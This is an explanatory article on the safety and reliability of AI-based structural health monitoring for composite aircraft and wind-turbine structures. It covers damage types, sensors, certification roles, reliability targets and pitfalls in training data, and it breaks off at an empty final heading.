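# Safety and reliability of AI-based monitoring of load-bearing composite structures

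## How composite structures are damaged and how a monitor detects it

A fibre composite consists of thin, strong fibres set in a resin. The fibres carry most of the load, and the resin binds them and passes stress between them. Manufacturers stack sheets of this material, with the fibres of each sheet running in a chosen direction, and cure the stack into a single part called a laminate. Laminates are light for their strength, so makers of aircraft and wind turbines use them where the loads are large. However, they can suffer serious internal damage that leaves little or no trace on the surface. A monitor looks for this damage using sensors that stay on the structure permanently and software that assesses damage from their signals. Engineers call this structural health monitoring (SHM). It differs from inspection, in which a person or a portable instrument checks the structure at set intervals.

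Large airliners now depend on carbon-fibre-reinforced plastic (CFRP). Composites make up 50% of the Boeing 787's weight and 53% of the Airbus A350's, according to *Guided Wave Propagation in a Realistic CFRP Fuselage Panel* (Sellami, Memmolo and Hornung, 2025). Airbus (2017) reports that most of the A350's wing is carbon composite, including upper and lower covers 32 metres long and six metres wide.

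Wind-turbine blades are mostly glass fibre, which costs less than carbon fibre. Inside the shell, thick strips called spar caps run along the blade and take the bending load, and internal walls called shear webs join them. *Mechanical Behavior and Damage Mode Identification* explains that the webs are typically glass fibre with layers at ±45°. Ennis, Das and Norris write that manufacturers use either glass fibre or carbon for the spar caps. The US Department of Energy's *optimized carbon fiber composites wind turbine blade design* says that carbon spar caps reduce blade mass by 25%, but that manufacturers have historically avoided carbon because of its price. None of the 4–8 MW turbines installed in 2015 used it, according to older slides from the Department of Energy. Ultrasonic waves travel through a laminate at speeds that depend on its material, thickness and layer directions, so a monitoring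 method that works on a thin carbon skin must be tested again on a thick glass-fibre spar.

### Fatigue, impact and failed bonds

*Carbon Fibre-Reinforced Polymer Composites for Automotive Powertrain Components* describes the rough order in which repeated loading damages a laminate. Small cracks appear first in the resin, mainly in layers whose fibres lie across the load. The part still carries its load, but the cracks redistribute stress and lead to the next stage, in which fibres come loose from the resin and neighbouring layers separate (delamination). Stiffness falls, and engineers often treat a loss of about 10–15% as the limit before failure. The last stage, in which the fibres break, is quick. However, *Reliability-based lifetime fatigue damage assessment of offshore composite wind turbine blades* (2024) reports that some fibres also break early, alongside the first resin cracks.

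Metal behaves more simply. Fatigue in a metal part usually produces one principal crack, and over much of its life that crack grows according to the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here *a* is the crack length, *N* is the number of load cycles, ΔK is the range of stress intensity at the crack tip during one cycle, and *C* and *m* are constants that engineers measure for each alloy. An inspector who finds a crack of known length can therefore estimate how many cycles remain before the crack becomes dangerous.

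A laminate has no single crack length to put into such a formula. Ahmed and Banerjee (2026), in *Ultrasonic Assessment of Precursor Fatigue Damage in CFRP Composites*, describe how resin cracks, loosened fibres, splits and broken fibres start independently and interact. Meanwhile, the part keeps most of its stiffness. A measured loss of stiffness doesn't identify the type of damage, because different mixtures of damage can produce similar losses. *A Puck-informed mode-resolved phase-field fatigue framework for unidirectional composites* (2026) argues that fatigue life depends on which mechanism is active. *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, acknowledges the same gap for impact damage. It says that analysis would need a measure of severity equivalent to a metal's crack length, and that engineers will often have to test instead. It accepts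 an argument based on slow growth only where the applicant can show that growth is slow, stable and predictable.

Impact is the other main source of damage. No fibres run through the thickness of a laminate, so little besides resin holds the layers together. When a dropped tool or a stone bends the skin, the resin can crack on the far side. The cracks run back to the nearest boundary between layers, where the layers separate. The surface may show only a shallow dent. Engineers call this barely visible impact damage, which the FAA defines as the likely impact damage at the threshold of reliable detection by eye. Dents of 0.3–0.5 mm suggest its presence, according to *Characterisation and Application of Bio-Inspired Hybrid Composite Sensors*. A 25-gram bird that hits a light aircraft at take-off or landing speed delivers about 12–33 joules, and *Multiscale Characterization and Evaluation of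 Low-Energy Bird-Strike Damage in CFRP* reports that impacts in this range readily cause such damage.

Delamination weakens a laminate most in compression, because separated layers buckle more easily than a solid laminate. Sources differ on how much strength is lost. Sellami and colleagues write that compressive strength may fall to around 60% of its original value, while *In-situ detection of delamination reinitiation in carbon fiber reinforced polymers* reports a fall of up to 60%, which would leave only 40%. A designer therefore needs test data for the actual laminate. Aircraft designers allow for hidden damage by keeping strains low, usually limiting compressive strain to 0.3–0.4%. The FAA also expects a structure with barely visible damage to carry ultimate load, the highest load expected in service multiplied by a safety factor. An alarm for barely visible damage on an airliner therefore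 does not by itself indicate that the wing is about to fail.

Disbonds occur where two parts meet. Stringers are stiffeners that run along the inside of a wing or fuselage skin. A low-energy impact can separate a stringer from the skin, and the two then no longer share the load. A disbond leaves a gap that disturbs an ultrasonic wave. A weak bond is harder to find because the surfaces touch, even though poor chemical adhesion has left the joint weaker than expected. Normal inspection methods cannot detect it. In 2009 the FAA wrote that no technology for finding weak bonds had proved reliable at production scale.

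### What each sensing method detects and misses

**Guided waves** are ultrasonic waves that travel along a thin structure from one sensor to another. Damage scatters them, delays them or changes their shape, so a few sensors can monitor a wide area, including the inside of the laminate. As a rule of thumb, the damage must be at least half a wavelength long to be detected. Sellami and colleagues measured a wave speed of about 5,290 metres per second at 250 kHz, which gives a wavelength of about 21 mm and a nominal limit of about 11 mm. They note that good signal processing can reveal smaller damage.

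Early fatigue is harder to detect. Ahmed and Banerjee review tests on five carbon-fibre strips, each 25 mm wide, that ran to 300,000 load cycles. The first waves to reach the sensor hardly changed. The tail of the signal, which consists of waves that have scattered many times, began to shift measurably at about 120,000–160,000 cycles, whereas visible delamination in a separate strip began near one million. A monitor that uses only the first arrival would have missed this stage. In related tests, a measure of distortion in the guided waves fell by as much as 26.8% while the strips rested unloaded for eight hours, so a difference in the delay between loading and measurement can be mistaken for a change in damage.

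**Acoustic emission** monitoring records the elastic waves that cracks and other defects release when they grow. It uses passive piezoelectric sensors, which send no pulse, as *Advances, Challenges, and Recommendations for Non-Destructive Testing Technologies* describes. The method can detect very small cracks as they form, and *Health Monitoring of Offshore Wind Structures* rates it as relatively mature for blades. Because the waves come from growing damage, the recorder has to be running at the time. A delamination that formed while the system was off, and has since stopped growing, may emit little or nothing.

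**Strain gauges and optical fibres** measure how much the structure stretches. A common optical sensor is the fibre Bragg grating, a short section of fibre with a regular pattern that reflects light of wavelength λ = 2nΛ, where *n* is the fibre's effective refractive index and Λ is the spacing of the pattern. Stretching the fibre changes the spacing and shifts the reflected wavelength. One fibre can hold many gratings, and electrical interference does not affect them, but temperature also shifts the wavelength. Coverage is mostly local, so damage between sensors can go undetected. *Machine Learning for Structural Health Monitoring of Aerospace Structures* (2025) also warns that an optical fibre laid between the layers is itself a defect from which cracks and delamination can start.

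Vibration methods measure changes in a structure's natural frequencies or in the shapes it takes as it vibrates. They need few sensors and no advance knowledge of where damage will occur, but something must excite the structure, as *Damage Identification in Composite Wind Turbine Blades* points out. They are also not very sensitive to small damage. Natural frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so a 10% loss of stiffness throughout a blade would lower its frequencies by only about 5%, and a small delamination changes them far less.

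**Microphones placed away from a blade** can detect some damage without any equipment on the blade. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Remote detection of internal and subsurface damage in wind turbine blades*, pointed 112 microphones at a model rotor of 1.25 metres radius in a wind tunnel. One blade had a 125 mm crack along its trailing edge. Such a crack thickens the edge, so the air leaves it in regular vortices, which produce a tone. The tone's frequency was between 0.15 and 0.25 times *U*/*h*, where *U* is the air speed and *h* is the thickness of the edge, so a wider opening gives a lower tone. Leading-edge erosion also changes the noise, in a way that depends on the turbulence of the incoming air. The method cannot detect deep internal damage, because such damage does not alter the airflow. To detect that, the team heated another blade with halogen lamps and used an infrared camera,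 which showed temperature differences over a delaminated shear web.

### From pulse to alarm

Sellami and colleagues took a guided-wave reading on a carbon-fibre fuselage panel without using machine learning, which makes each step easy to follow. The panel measured 1.26 by 1.15 metres, with a skin 2.36 mm thick and six stringers. The researchers glued piezoelectric discs to it. These discs deform when a voltage is applied and produce a voltage when deformed, so each can send or receive guided waves.

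To start a reading, one disc sends a pulse of five sine cycles at 250 kHz into the skin. The other discs record the wave as it passes. The equipment averages ten recordings to reduce noise, and then another disc sends the pulse. With 25 discs, this gave as many as 421 paths across the panel.

Software then compares each recording with its baseline, the signal from the same path before the damage, and reduces the difference to a damage index. Two of the formulas in the study show what is at stake in the choice:

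- energy index: the sum, over all samples, of (x₁ − x₂)²
- correlation index: 1 − r

Here x₁ is the baseline, x₂ is the current signal, and r is the correlation coefficient between them, which equals 1 when the two have the same shape. If the glue ages and every sample of the current signal shrinks by a tenth, the energy index rises even though the panel is sound, while the correlation index stays at zero. A temperature change shifts the wave in time, which raises both indices.

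To locate damage, the software spreads each path's index over the points near that path, adds up the contributions of all paths at each point, and divides by the highest total to produce a map scaled from 0 to 1. The highest value on the map is therefore always 1, even when the panel is sound, so the map can show where damage is most likely but not whether there is any. An alarm needs a threshold on the index itself, set high enough that readings from the sound structure rarely cross it. Sellami and colleagues applied thresholds to the map to sharpen the image, but did not discuss how to set one.

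Their results depended on the number of paths. In one part of the panel, after impacts of up to 20 joules, the energy index located the damage with 421 paths but not with 55. With 55 paths, only a third index, the root-mean-square difference, still worked. In another part, after impacts of up to 50 joules, ten sensors with 53 paths did not detect the damage, while 25 sensors with 292 paths identified the right area but not a single unambiguous spot. A hand-held ultrasonic scan confirmed slight, invisible damage. The researchers report no false alarms there, but they tested a single panel in a workshop at about 19–23 °C, not an aircraft in service.

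### The steps that machine learning replaces

Machine learning uses the same pulse and discs but replaces the calculations that follow, in particular the choice of formula. Kapuria and Abhishek (2026), in *A Multi-Fidelity Convolutional Autoencoder—Transfer Learning Framework for Guided-Wave-Based Damage Diagnosis*, trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a signal into a few numbers and then rebuilds the signal from them. If the rebuilt signal closely matches the original, those numbers contain most of what distinguishes one signal from another, and nobody has to decide in advance whether energy or correlation matters more. A second network uses the numbers and the pulse frequency to estimate the location and size of the damage. They trained both networks on easily produced simulated signals and then adjusted them with a small set of measured ones.

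The predictions fit closely, with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, above 0.93 for location and 0.99 for size. But the measured signals came from an aluminium plate with a block attached to stand in for damage. Sellami and colleagues point out that attached masses and real impact damage affect guided waves quite differently, so the result supports the training method but doesn't show how well it would estimate the size of a delamination. The method also still needs a baseline, which now comes from examples of the undamaged structure in the training data, and a threshold, because someone must decide which network outputs count as an alarm.

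The network's required output depends on the level of diagnosis. Engineers commonly use a scale that goes back to Rytter and has four levels: whether damage is present, where it is, how large it is, and how much life remains. Newer versions add the type of damage. Each level builds on the ones before, and some monitors work through them in order. *Machine Learning for Structural Health Monitoring of Aerospace Structures* describes a system by Rautela and colleagues for a carbon-fibre panel in which one network detects whether damage is present, with 99.1% accuracy, and a second estimates its position only if the first has found some. Probability of detection, the usual measure of a monitor's sensitivity, concerns only the presence of damage. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Ahmed and Banerjee could follow early fatigue over hundreds of thousands of cycles, but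 they concluded that their measurements do not yet reliably predict remaining strength or life.

The level also determines what training data the builder needs. In supervised learning, the model learns from signals that people have labelled, such as "undamaged", "delamination, 20 mm" or "disbond at stringer 3". It can then name and size damage, but only of the kinds in its training set, and labelled signals from damaged aircraft or blades are scarce. In novelty detection, the model learns only from signals of the undamaged structure and flags whatever differs from them. An autoencoder can also be used for this, with the error in its rebuilt signal as the damage index. Such a model needs no examples of damage and can react to kinds that nobody foresaw. However, its alarm means only that something has changed, and the cause may be a loose sensor or cold weather. *Machine Learning for Structural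 Health Monitoring of Aerospace Structures* rates unsupervised methods, which include novelty detection, as harder to interpret and more prone to false alarms when conditions vary.

The review also includes an in-flight test of unsupervised learning. Alvarez-Montoya and colleagues recorded strain from optical fibres on the wing spar of a small unmanned aircraft during 16 flights, six with the spar undamaged and ten with artificial damage. Their software grouped the readings by flight condition before checking them for damage, and was 98.1% accurate.

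## Deciding what the monitor is for and how reliable it must be

The monitor on the small unmanned aircraft had an accuracy of 98.1%. That accuracy could be ample or far too low, depending on what else protects a structure when its monitor is wrong. A builder therefore has to decide the monitor's role before choosing sensors or collecting data.

### Three roles

A monitor's least demanding role is to supply extra information while every inspection goes ahead as before. If it misses a delamination, the structure is as safe as it would be without the monitor, provided that nobody inspects less carefully because no alarm has sounded. Civil aviation has mostly stayed close to this role. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) reports that airlines use automated health monitoring only for non-critical tasks or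 to avoid unplanned repairs. According to the FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), airlines do not need authorisation for extra tasks they add themselves if those tasks do not affect airworthiness.

In the second role, the monitor replaces an inspection, which requires the regulator's agreement (maintenance credit). Missed damage matters in this role because nobody will inspect that spot on the usual date. The monitor must also cover everything that the inspection covered. A technician who checks a wing skin for dents can also see worn paint or damaged lightning protection, and the FAA requires maintenance to find both problems where the paint and lightning protection shield the structure. A guided-wave monitor designed to detect delaminations may not detect either problem.

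The *ATA MSG-3 SHM WG Detailed Proposal* (2009), from an airline-industry working group, suggests that engineers compare the monitor's abilities with each inspection requirement. MSG-3 is the method the industry uses to work out an aircraft's scheduled maintenance. If the monitor meets the whole requirement, engineers remove the inspection from the task list. If it meets only part, they keep a modified inspection. If it meets none, they keep the full inspection or the builder redesigns the monitor. Even after a monitor replaces an inspection, the part must remain accessible because technicians may have to return to the manual task when data are missing, as the FAA notes.

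The third role is sole safeguard, where no other check would find the damage before the structure fails. The operator of Titan, the carbon-fibre submersible that imploded in 2023, came close to giving its hull monitor this role. A design change can also give a monitor this role. *Route to Condition Based Maintenance in the Commercial Aviation Industry*, by Daverschot, van Doeselaar and colleagues at Airbus, lists lighter structures among the benefits of monitoring, because designers may no longer need to allow for some unlikely kinds of damage. But if a designer removes the material that let a part survive undetected damage, safety depends on the monitor instead.

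### Scheduled and automatic readings

The ATA MSG-3 SHM Working Group calls a monitor scheduled if a technician reads it at fixed intervals, and automated if it runs by itself and signals that maintenance is needed when it finds something. *Probability of detection, localization, and sizing* (Falcetelli, Yue and colleagues, 2022) bases the distinction on whether the sensors collect data at set times or continuously. If a recorder listens for acoustic emission on every flight but a technician downloads the data once a month, the monitor is scheduled under the first definition and automated under the second. Safety depends on the time from damage to action, and with this monitor a crack that forms soon after a download can remain unknown for four weeks.

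Guided waves suit scheduled readings because delaminations persist, whereas acoustic emission requires continuous recording. A monitor failure is easier to notice during scheduled readings, since a technician who plugs in a reader and gets no data knows at once that something is wrong. An automatic monitor raises no alarm whether it has lost power or found no damage, so it should also send a regular signal confirming that it is working.

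Some monitors record loads, temperature or humidity rather than detecting damage directly, and software uses these records to estimate how much damage is likely. Under the working group's proposal, such a monitor can change the interval, area or level of detail of an inspection, but the inspection is still required. An Airbus A350 already records up to 3,500 parameters, which Daverschot and colleagues want to use in this way. However, the fatigue models they describe are for metal structure. Flight loads are much less useful for estimating damage to a composite skin, where the main threat may be a tool dropped in the hangar.

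### What damage-tolerant design leaves to the monitor

Aircraft designers assume that damage will occur and that some of it will go unnoticed for a while. The FAA sorts damage to composite structure into five categories, according to how it is found and how much strength the structure must retain until then. EASA, the European regulator, adopted the same categories in *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* (2010). The reference loads are ultimate load and limit load, which is ultimate load divided by the safety factor. The last column below is an inference from the category definitions and not part of either regulator's guidance.

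| Category and examples | How the damage comes to light | Strength that must remain | What a monitor could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: barely visible impact damage, small delaminations | It may stay hidden for life | Ultimate load | Little for safety |
| 2: visible dents, deep gouges, larger delaminations | Scheduled or directed inspection | Above limit load | Earlier detection, or replacement of the inspection |
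| 3: large visible damage, damage that causes a fuel leak | Ground or flight staff notice within a few flights | Limit load or close to it | An automatic alarm where the signs are less obvious |
| 4: engine rotor burst, bird strike, severe hail | The crew know of the incident | Enough to complete the flight with limited manoeuvres | A first estimate of the extent |
| 5: collision with a vehicle, abnormally hard landing | Staff report the event | No level set in advance | An alarm when nobody reports it |

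Much laboratory work aims to detect barely visible impact damage. This damage belongs to category 1, which no scheduled inspection is meant to find, so a monitor that detects it has no inspection to replace. More useful targets are category 2 damage and the category 5 events that leave no clear mark on a composite skin. After such an event, safety currently depends on a driver or mechanic reporting the collision.

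The boundary between categories 1 and 2 is the smallest damage that the chosen inspection method finds reliably. If a monitor replaces a visual inspection and raises an alarm only at larger damage, the boundary moves up. The manufacturer then has to show that the structure carries ultimate load for life with that larger damage, which may require new tests.

How damage behaves after it appears also affects the monitor's task. The regulators accept three approaches.

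Under the **no-growth** approach, the manufacturer shows by repeated-load tests that the damage does not spread. This suits many impacts on composites because, as an FAA rotorcraft rule in the Federal Register (2011) explains, repeated loading often makes damage in composites grow very little, whereas an impact can reduce strength immediately. The danger is that the part may fly for a long time in its weakened state. A monitor can shorten that time, but it has to recognise the damage at its original size, because the damage will not grow and produce a clearer signal later.

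For the **slow growth** approach, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the damage spreads at a slow, stable and predictable rate. Inspectors must have a very high chance of finding the damage after it becomes detectable and before it reduces strength to limit load. A monitor has several chances to detect it in that period, and detection gets easier as the damage grows.

In arrested growth, damage spreads until a design feature stops it, such as a joint, a reinforcement or a change in thickness. Tests must show that it reliably stops before strength falls to limit load. The monitor can therefore be designed to detect damage that has spread as far as that feature. For a glued joint whose failure would destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer can work out the largest disbond that still leaves the required strength and add features that prevent a larger one. A monitor that reliably detects disbonds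 of that size can then limit how long the weakened joint stays in use.

Under all three approaches, someone must repair or replace a part once known damage has reduced its strength below ultimate load. The FAA expects the manufacturer to choose inspection intervals with this in mind, considering how likely the damage is and how much strength it leaves.

### A worked example: exposure to undetected damage

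The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe a real aircraft. A serious impact damages a part once in 100,000 flights. The damage does not grow, but it weakens the part so much that a load capable of breaking it occurs once in 1,000,000 flights. The risk of failure on an average flight is roughly:

chance of an impact × mean number of flights before repair × chance of a breaking load

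If a perfect inspection takes place every 5,000 flights, damage remains for 2,500 flights on average, because an impact is equally likely at any point in the interval. The risk is 1/100,000 × 2,500 × 1/1,000,000, or 2.5 in 100 million per flight.

Now the operator adds a monitor that technicians read every 10 flights. It catches 90% of damage at the first reading, after five flights on average. It never catches the other 10%, which remains for an average of 2,500 flights until the inspection. The mean exposure is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2,500, or about 255 flights, and the risk falls about tenfold. If the operator then drops the inspection, missed damage remains until the aircraft retires, which is 25,000 flights on average over a life of 50,000. The mean exposure rises to about 2,500 flights, and the risk returns to its level before the monitor was added.

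| Arrangement | Mean exposure (flights) | Risk per 100 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| Inspection, plus a monitor that catches 90%, read every 10 flights | 255 | 0.25 |
| The same monitor and inspection, with a reading every flight | 250 | 0.25 |
| Inspection, plus a monitor that catches 99%, read every 10 flights | 30 | 0.03 |
| Monitor that catches 90%, read every 10 flights, no inspection | 2,505 | 2.5 |

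Reading the monitor ten times as often hardly changes the risk, while reducing the share of damage it misses from 10% to 1% lowers the risk more than eightfold. Missed damage accounts for 250 of the 255 flights of exposure, so a builder gains far more from finding out what the monitor misses, and why, than from more frequent readings.

These figures all assume that if the monitor misses damage once, it will miss it at every later reading. If each reading instead had an independent 90% chance of detecting the damage, the mean exposure would be about six flights and the inspection would add almost nothing. Schubert Kabban and Derriso, writing for the US Air Force in 2011, took a view close to this. They expected a continuous monitor to detect, almost with certainty, any damage clearly above its minimum detectable size, because it can compare each reading with earlier ones. That is reasonable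 for large damage within reach of the sensors. But a delamination that lies between two sensor paths stays there, and a model that fails to detect a certain kind of disbond will make the same mistake with the same signal. Repeated readings help least when the damage does not grow. A builder who wants to count readings as separate chances of detection needs evidence that the misses are independent.

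Assuming perfect inspections, on the other hand, biases the comparison against the monitor. Most field inspections are visual, and the FAA warns that dents can become shallower with time and that paint and dirt affect what an inspector sees. If each inspection had an independent 80% chance of finding the damage, the mean exposure with inspections alone would be 3,750 flights, which is more than with the monitor alone. The comparison should therefore use the measured performance of the inspection that the monitor would replace. It should also account for the aircraft's age, because missed damage accumulates without inspections, and by the end of its life an aircraft in the example has about twice the average risk.

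### How severity sets the required reliability

The acceptable risk depends on what happens when the part fails. For the systems of large aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines five classes of failure, each with a permitted average probability per flight hour:

- No safety effect: no limit.
- Minor, such as a slight loss of safety margin: about 1 in 1,000.
- Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries: about 1 in 100,000.
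- Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew: about 1 in 10 million.
- Catastrophic, meaning multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft: about 1 in a billion.

The last figure is very low. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 90 million hours, and the expected number of such failures in that time is 0.09.

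These limits apply to any system on which compliance with the wing's structural rules depends, but not to the wing itself. A monitor that replaces a required inspection of a wing spar appears to fall under the limits. If a monitor only adds information, a missed alarm has much less serious consequences.

A monitor can fall short in two ways that need separate treatment. The first is that it can break down without anyone noticing. This harms nobody on its own but becomes dangerous if damage follows, so the ATA MSG-3 SHM Working Group considers a hidden failure of a safety-critical monitor together with failure of the structure it monitors. For hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, the FAA wants designers first to eliminate them where practical and then to limit how long they can last. One accepted method is to keep the product of the failure rate and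 the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. A monitor that fails silently once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours, so an automatic self-test would suit it better than a yearly hangar check.

A monitor that is working properly can also miss damage. Self-tests don't reveal this, so the builder needs a requirement for the share of damage that the monitor catches. Daverschot and colleagues argue that performance requirements for artificial intelligence must come from a numerical safety assessment of the whole system. In the worked example, the target is one structural failure in a billion flights, and the monitor takes readings every 10 flights. If perfect inspections continue every 5,000 flights, the monitor must catch about 96% of serious damage. Without them, it must catch about 99.6%. Demonstrating the first figure with 95% confidence would take nearly 80 independent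 damage cases without a miss, and demonstrating the second would take nearly 800.

A passenger aircraft and an unmanned wind turbine therefore need different monitors, even if the sensors are the same. A wing failure can kill everyone on board, and the pilots cannot stop in mid-air when an alarm sounds. If a blade breaks on an offshore turbine with nobody nearby, the owner loses the blade, perhaps the whole turbine, and the income from its electricity. The operator can also stop the rotor when an alarm sounds and send someone to inspect it. It seems reasonable to accept a higher risk for the turbine, although this is inferred from the consequences, not taken from a turbine standard. If the target in the example were 1 in 10 million, the monitor would need to catch only about 60% of serious damage, even with no inspections.

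A wind turbine needs a more reliable monitor when people come within reach of its blades. A turbine beside a road can injure passers-by, and technicians regularly climb offshore towers. An owner who accepts a less reliable monitor for an empty site should not rely on it to decide whether a crew can safely approach the turbine.

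## Collecting training and test data that represent service

In the worked example, proving that a monitor catches 96% of serious damage took nearly 80 independent damage cases. Few builders could find that many damaged wings or blades of one design. Serious damage is rare, and operators repair or scrap damaged structures, often before anyone has recorded their signals. Researchers who want more cases must damage structures on purpose, which is expensive, and each structure can go from sound to damaged only once. Kapuria and Abhishek call the cost and difficulty of such measurements a major obstacle to using deep learning in monitors.

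Undamaged structures can provide new readings every day, but readings from damaged ones are harder to get. Most datasets therefore contain few damaged structures, and many use something that resembles damage in place of real damage.

### Substitutes for real damage

| Substitute | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coupons (small test strips) | Real fatigue or impact damage at low cost | Stiffeners, joints, curvature and long wave paths |
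| Stiffened panels | Real damage near stiffeners and changes of thickness | The surrounding structure, flight loads, weather and ageing |
| Full-size tests | True geometry, wiring and sensor spacing | Variety, because most programmes can afford only one or two structures |
| Attached masses, tape or magnets | Dozens of positions on one plate, which stays intact | Any change inside the laminate |
| Simulation | Many cases of exactly known size and position | Glue, noise, manufacturing variation and anything the equations simplify |

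Researchers often simulate damage with attached objects because they can move them and repeat the test. *WaveGraphNet* (Sharma, Bharade and Fink, 2026) uses readings from a carbon-fibre plate with an aluminium disc taped to it. Pinello, Cadini and Lomazzi (2025) stuck rubber tape to their plates in *MPCA-based Domain Adaptation for Transfer Learning with Ultrasonic Guided Waves*. A disc adds mass and absorbs part of the wave, whereas a delamination adds no mass but divides the laminate into thinner layers that carry waves at different speeds. An attached disc is therefore suitable for testing how well a system locates damage, but not how sensitive it is to delaminations.

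Real damage takes longer to produce. For *Physics-Informed Framework for Impact Identification in Aerospace Composites*, Marinho, Loendersloot and colleagues (2026) dropped weights on a stiffened thermoplastic panel 73 times, at four places, with energies from about 4 to 81 joules. They scanned the panel with ultrasound after every impact. Delamination appeared at 50 joules in one place but not until 60 joules in another, so impact energy alone is a poor label for damage.

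Their model uses six sensors to estimate the energy of an impact and does not detect damage. The study still illustrates why readings from a sound panel cannot replace readings from a damaged one. The panel responded differently to impacts once it was damaged. When training included only about a quarter of the damaged cases, the estimates for the hardest impacts scattered widely. When it included about 60%, the estimates followed the true values more closely, although some were still more than 10% off.

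Dadashbaki, Pillai and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Structural Health Monitoring of Composite Wind Turbine Blades using Guided Waves*, found rank correlations of 93–95% between simulated and measured signals from small blades. Even with a match this close, the simulation's error may be larger than the difference between a sound and a damaged blade, which is what a monitor has to detect. The error can also grow with the damage. When Kapuria and Abhishek compared their fast simulation with a more detailed one, the two differed more for a notch 2 mm deep than for one 0.5 mm deep.

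### Public datasets

Public datasets let builders compare methods on the same signals. These three contain guided-wave or similar ultrasonic readings from composite plates:

| Dataset | Specimens | Damage | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Guided Waves (first set) | One carbon-fibre plate, 500 × 500 × 2 mm, with 12 sensors | Aluminium disc at 28 positions | 28 with the disc, 60 without |
| UGW-3Mat-2SN | Three plates of glass fibre, Kevlar or both, 200 × 300 × 4 mm | Rubber tape, 20 mm across, at 16 or 32 positions | One per position for each of five combinations of plate and sensor layout |
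| UNESP-CONCEPT | One composite plate with four sensors | Eleven degrees of damage | Twelve classes, including the undamaged state |

The figures for Open Guided Waves describe the subset that Sharma and colleagues used, which excludes readings with more than one disc. Pinello and colleagues published the second set. *Data-driven Identification of Parametric Governing Equations of Dynamical Systems* (2023) used the third set to test a method for distinguishing degrees of damage.

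The three sets contain five plates in total. They are suitable for comparing algorithms, but not for measuring how much performance varies from one carbon-fibre panel to the next.

Two other public datasets supply part of what these plates lack. NASA's carbon-fibre fatigue dataset contains guided-wave readings from coupons under repeated loading and X-ray images of the damage that developed. Researchers at ETH Zurich tested a small wind-turbine blade in a climate chamber, with and without damage, so that others could check whether vibration-based monitoring can distinguish the effects of temperature from those of damage. Neither dataset replaces tests on a full-size structure in service.

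### How data leakage inflates accuracy

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during training. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) examines the problem in another field, camera-based waste sorting. Of the 30 studies it reviews, 20 split their data image by image and nine did not describe the split. None kept all the images of each object in the same set. The paper also cites brain-imaging research in which accuracy was higher when slices of one patient's scan appeared in both the training and test sets than when each patient appeared in only one.

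The same mistake is easy to make with guided-wave data. Signals differ from panel to panel because of the glue under each sensor, the exact sensor positions and small variations in the laminate. Two readings taken a minute apart on one panel are nearly identical.

Suppose a builder takes 100 readings from each of ten panels, five sound and five delaminated. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that the delaminations leave no trace in the signals.

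| | Split by reading | Split by specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 80 readings from each of the ten panels | All readings from eight panels |
| Test data | The other 20 readings from each panel | All readings from one sound and one delaminated panel |
| What the model can do | Match each reading to a panel and repeat that panel's label | Guess |
| Expected accuracy | Close to 100% | 50% |

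Splitting the data by reading rather than by panel gives a useless monitor a nearly perfect score. Real delaminations usually leave some trace in the readings, so a real model may score above 50% on new panels, but it would score close to 100% on panels it was trained on whether or not it had learned to detect delaminations.

The builder can repeat the split by specimen five times, holding out a different pair of panels each time, so that every panel is tested once. The sample size is then ten panels, however many readings each one supplied. If the model classified all ten correctly, the builder could be 95% confident only that it would classify at least about 74% of such panels correctly.

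A split by specimen can be stricter than service requires, because an installed monitor has a baseline from its own structure. A fair test may therefore give the model readings from the test panel before damage, but none from after. Recording every panel both before and after damage also prevents the model from using a panel's identity to tell whether it is damaged. However, if all the undamaged readings date from Monday and all the damaged ones from Tuesday, the model may learn the difference in temperature instead. Measuring a few panels that stay undamaged on both days will show whether this has happened.

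None of the composite studies described here ran the same model with both kinds of split, so the size of the effect for composite monitors remains uncertain.

### A two-stage classifier for turbine blades

The study by Dadashbaki and colleagues shows that high accuracy can be hard to interpret. They tested four glass-fibre blades, each 500 mm long. One was undamaged, one had erosion, and two had separated layers, with the separation running along one blade and across the other. Each damaged area measured 25 by 5 mm. Sensors on the blades sent and received guided waves at 150 kHz.

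The researchers turned each signal into five pictures of how its frequency content changed over time, each with different settings. They then adapted VGG16, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of pictures. Their classifier first detects whether a blade is damaged and then classifies the type of damage. They randomly assigned 80% of the pictures to training and validation and the other 20% to testing.

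On the experimental data, the classifier correctly classified all 400 test pictures of the sound blade, 389 of 400 for erosion, 389 of 400 for the lengthwise separation and 356 of 400 for the crosswise one, an average of 95.88%. The paper gives the size of the dataset as 2,000 pictures in total in one place and 2,000 per class in another.

Because each class contains only one blade, the label "has erosion" also identifies the second blade. The classifier could have reached its score by recognising damage, the individual blades or a mixture of the two. The random split makes the problem worse. If the dataset includes all five pictures of each signal, almost every test picture has a near-copy in the training data, because the chance that the other four all miss the training set is only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

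The simulated results better support the idea that the damage itself is recognisable, because simulated blades have no glue or manufacturing variation, so damage is the main difference between them. The researchers simulated one sound blade and nine damaged ones, with damage 15, 25 or 35 mm long, and reached 96.69%. However, they again split the pictures at random, and all the damage was 50 mm from the blade tip.

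The 95.88% result therefore shows that guided-wave signals can distinguish these four blades, but not how often the classifier would be right about a fifth. Dadashbaki and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept on stationary blades in controlled conditions, and they say that results from small blades need further validation before anyone applies them to full-size turbines. The waves travelled only about 125–175 mm between sensors, which helped to keep noise negligible. Sensors this close together would cover only a tiny area of a full-size blade. A more informative experiment would use several blades for each type of damage, record signals from each blade before and after the damage, and test the classifier on blades that were not used to train it.

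### Damage in a new place

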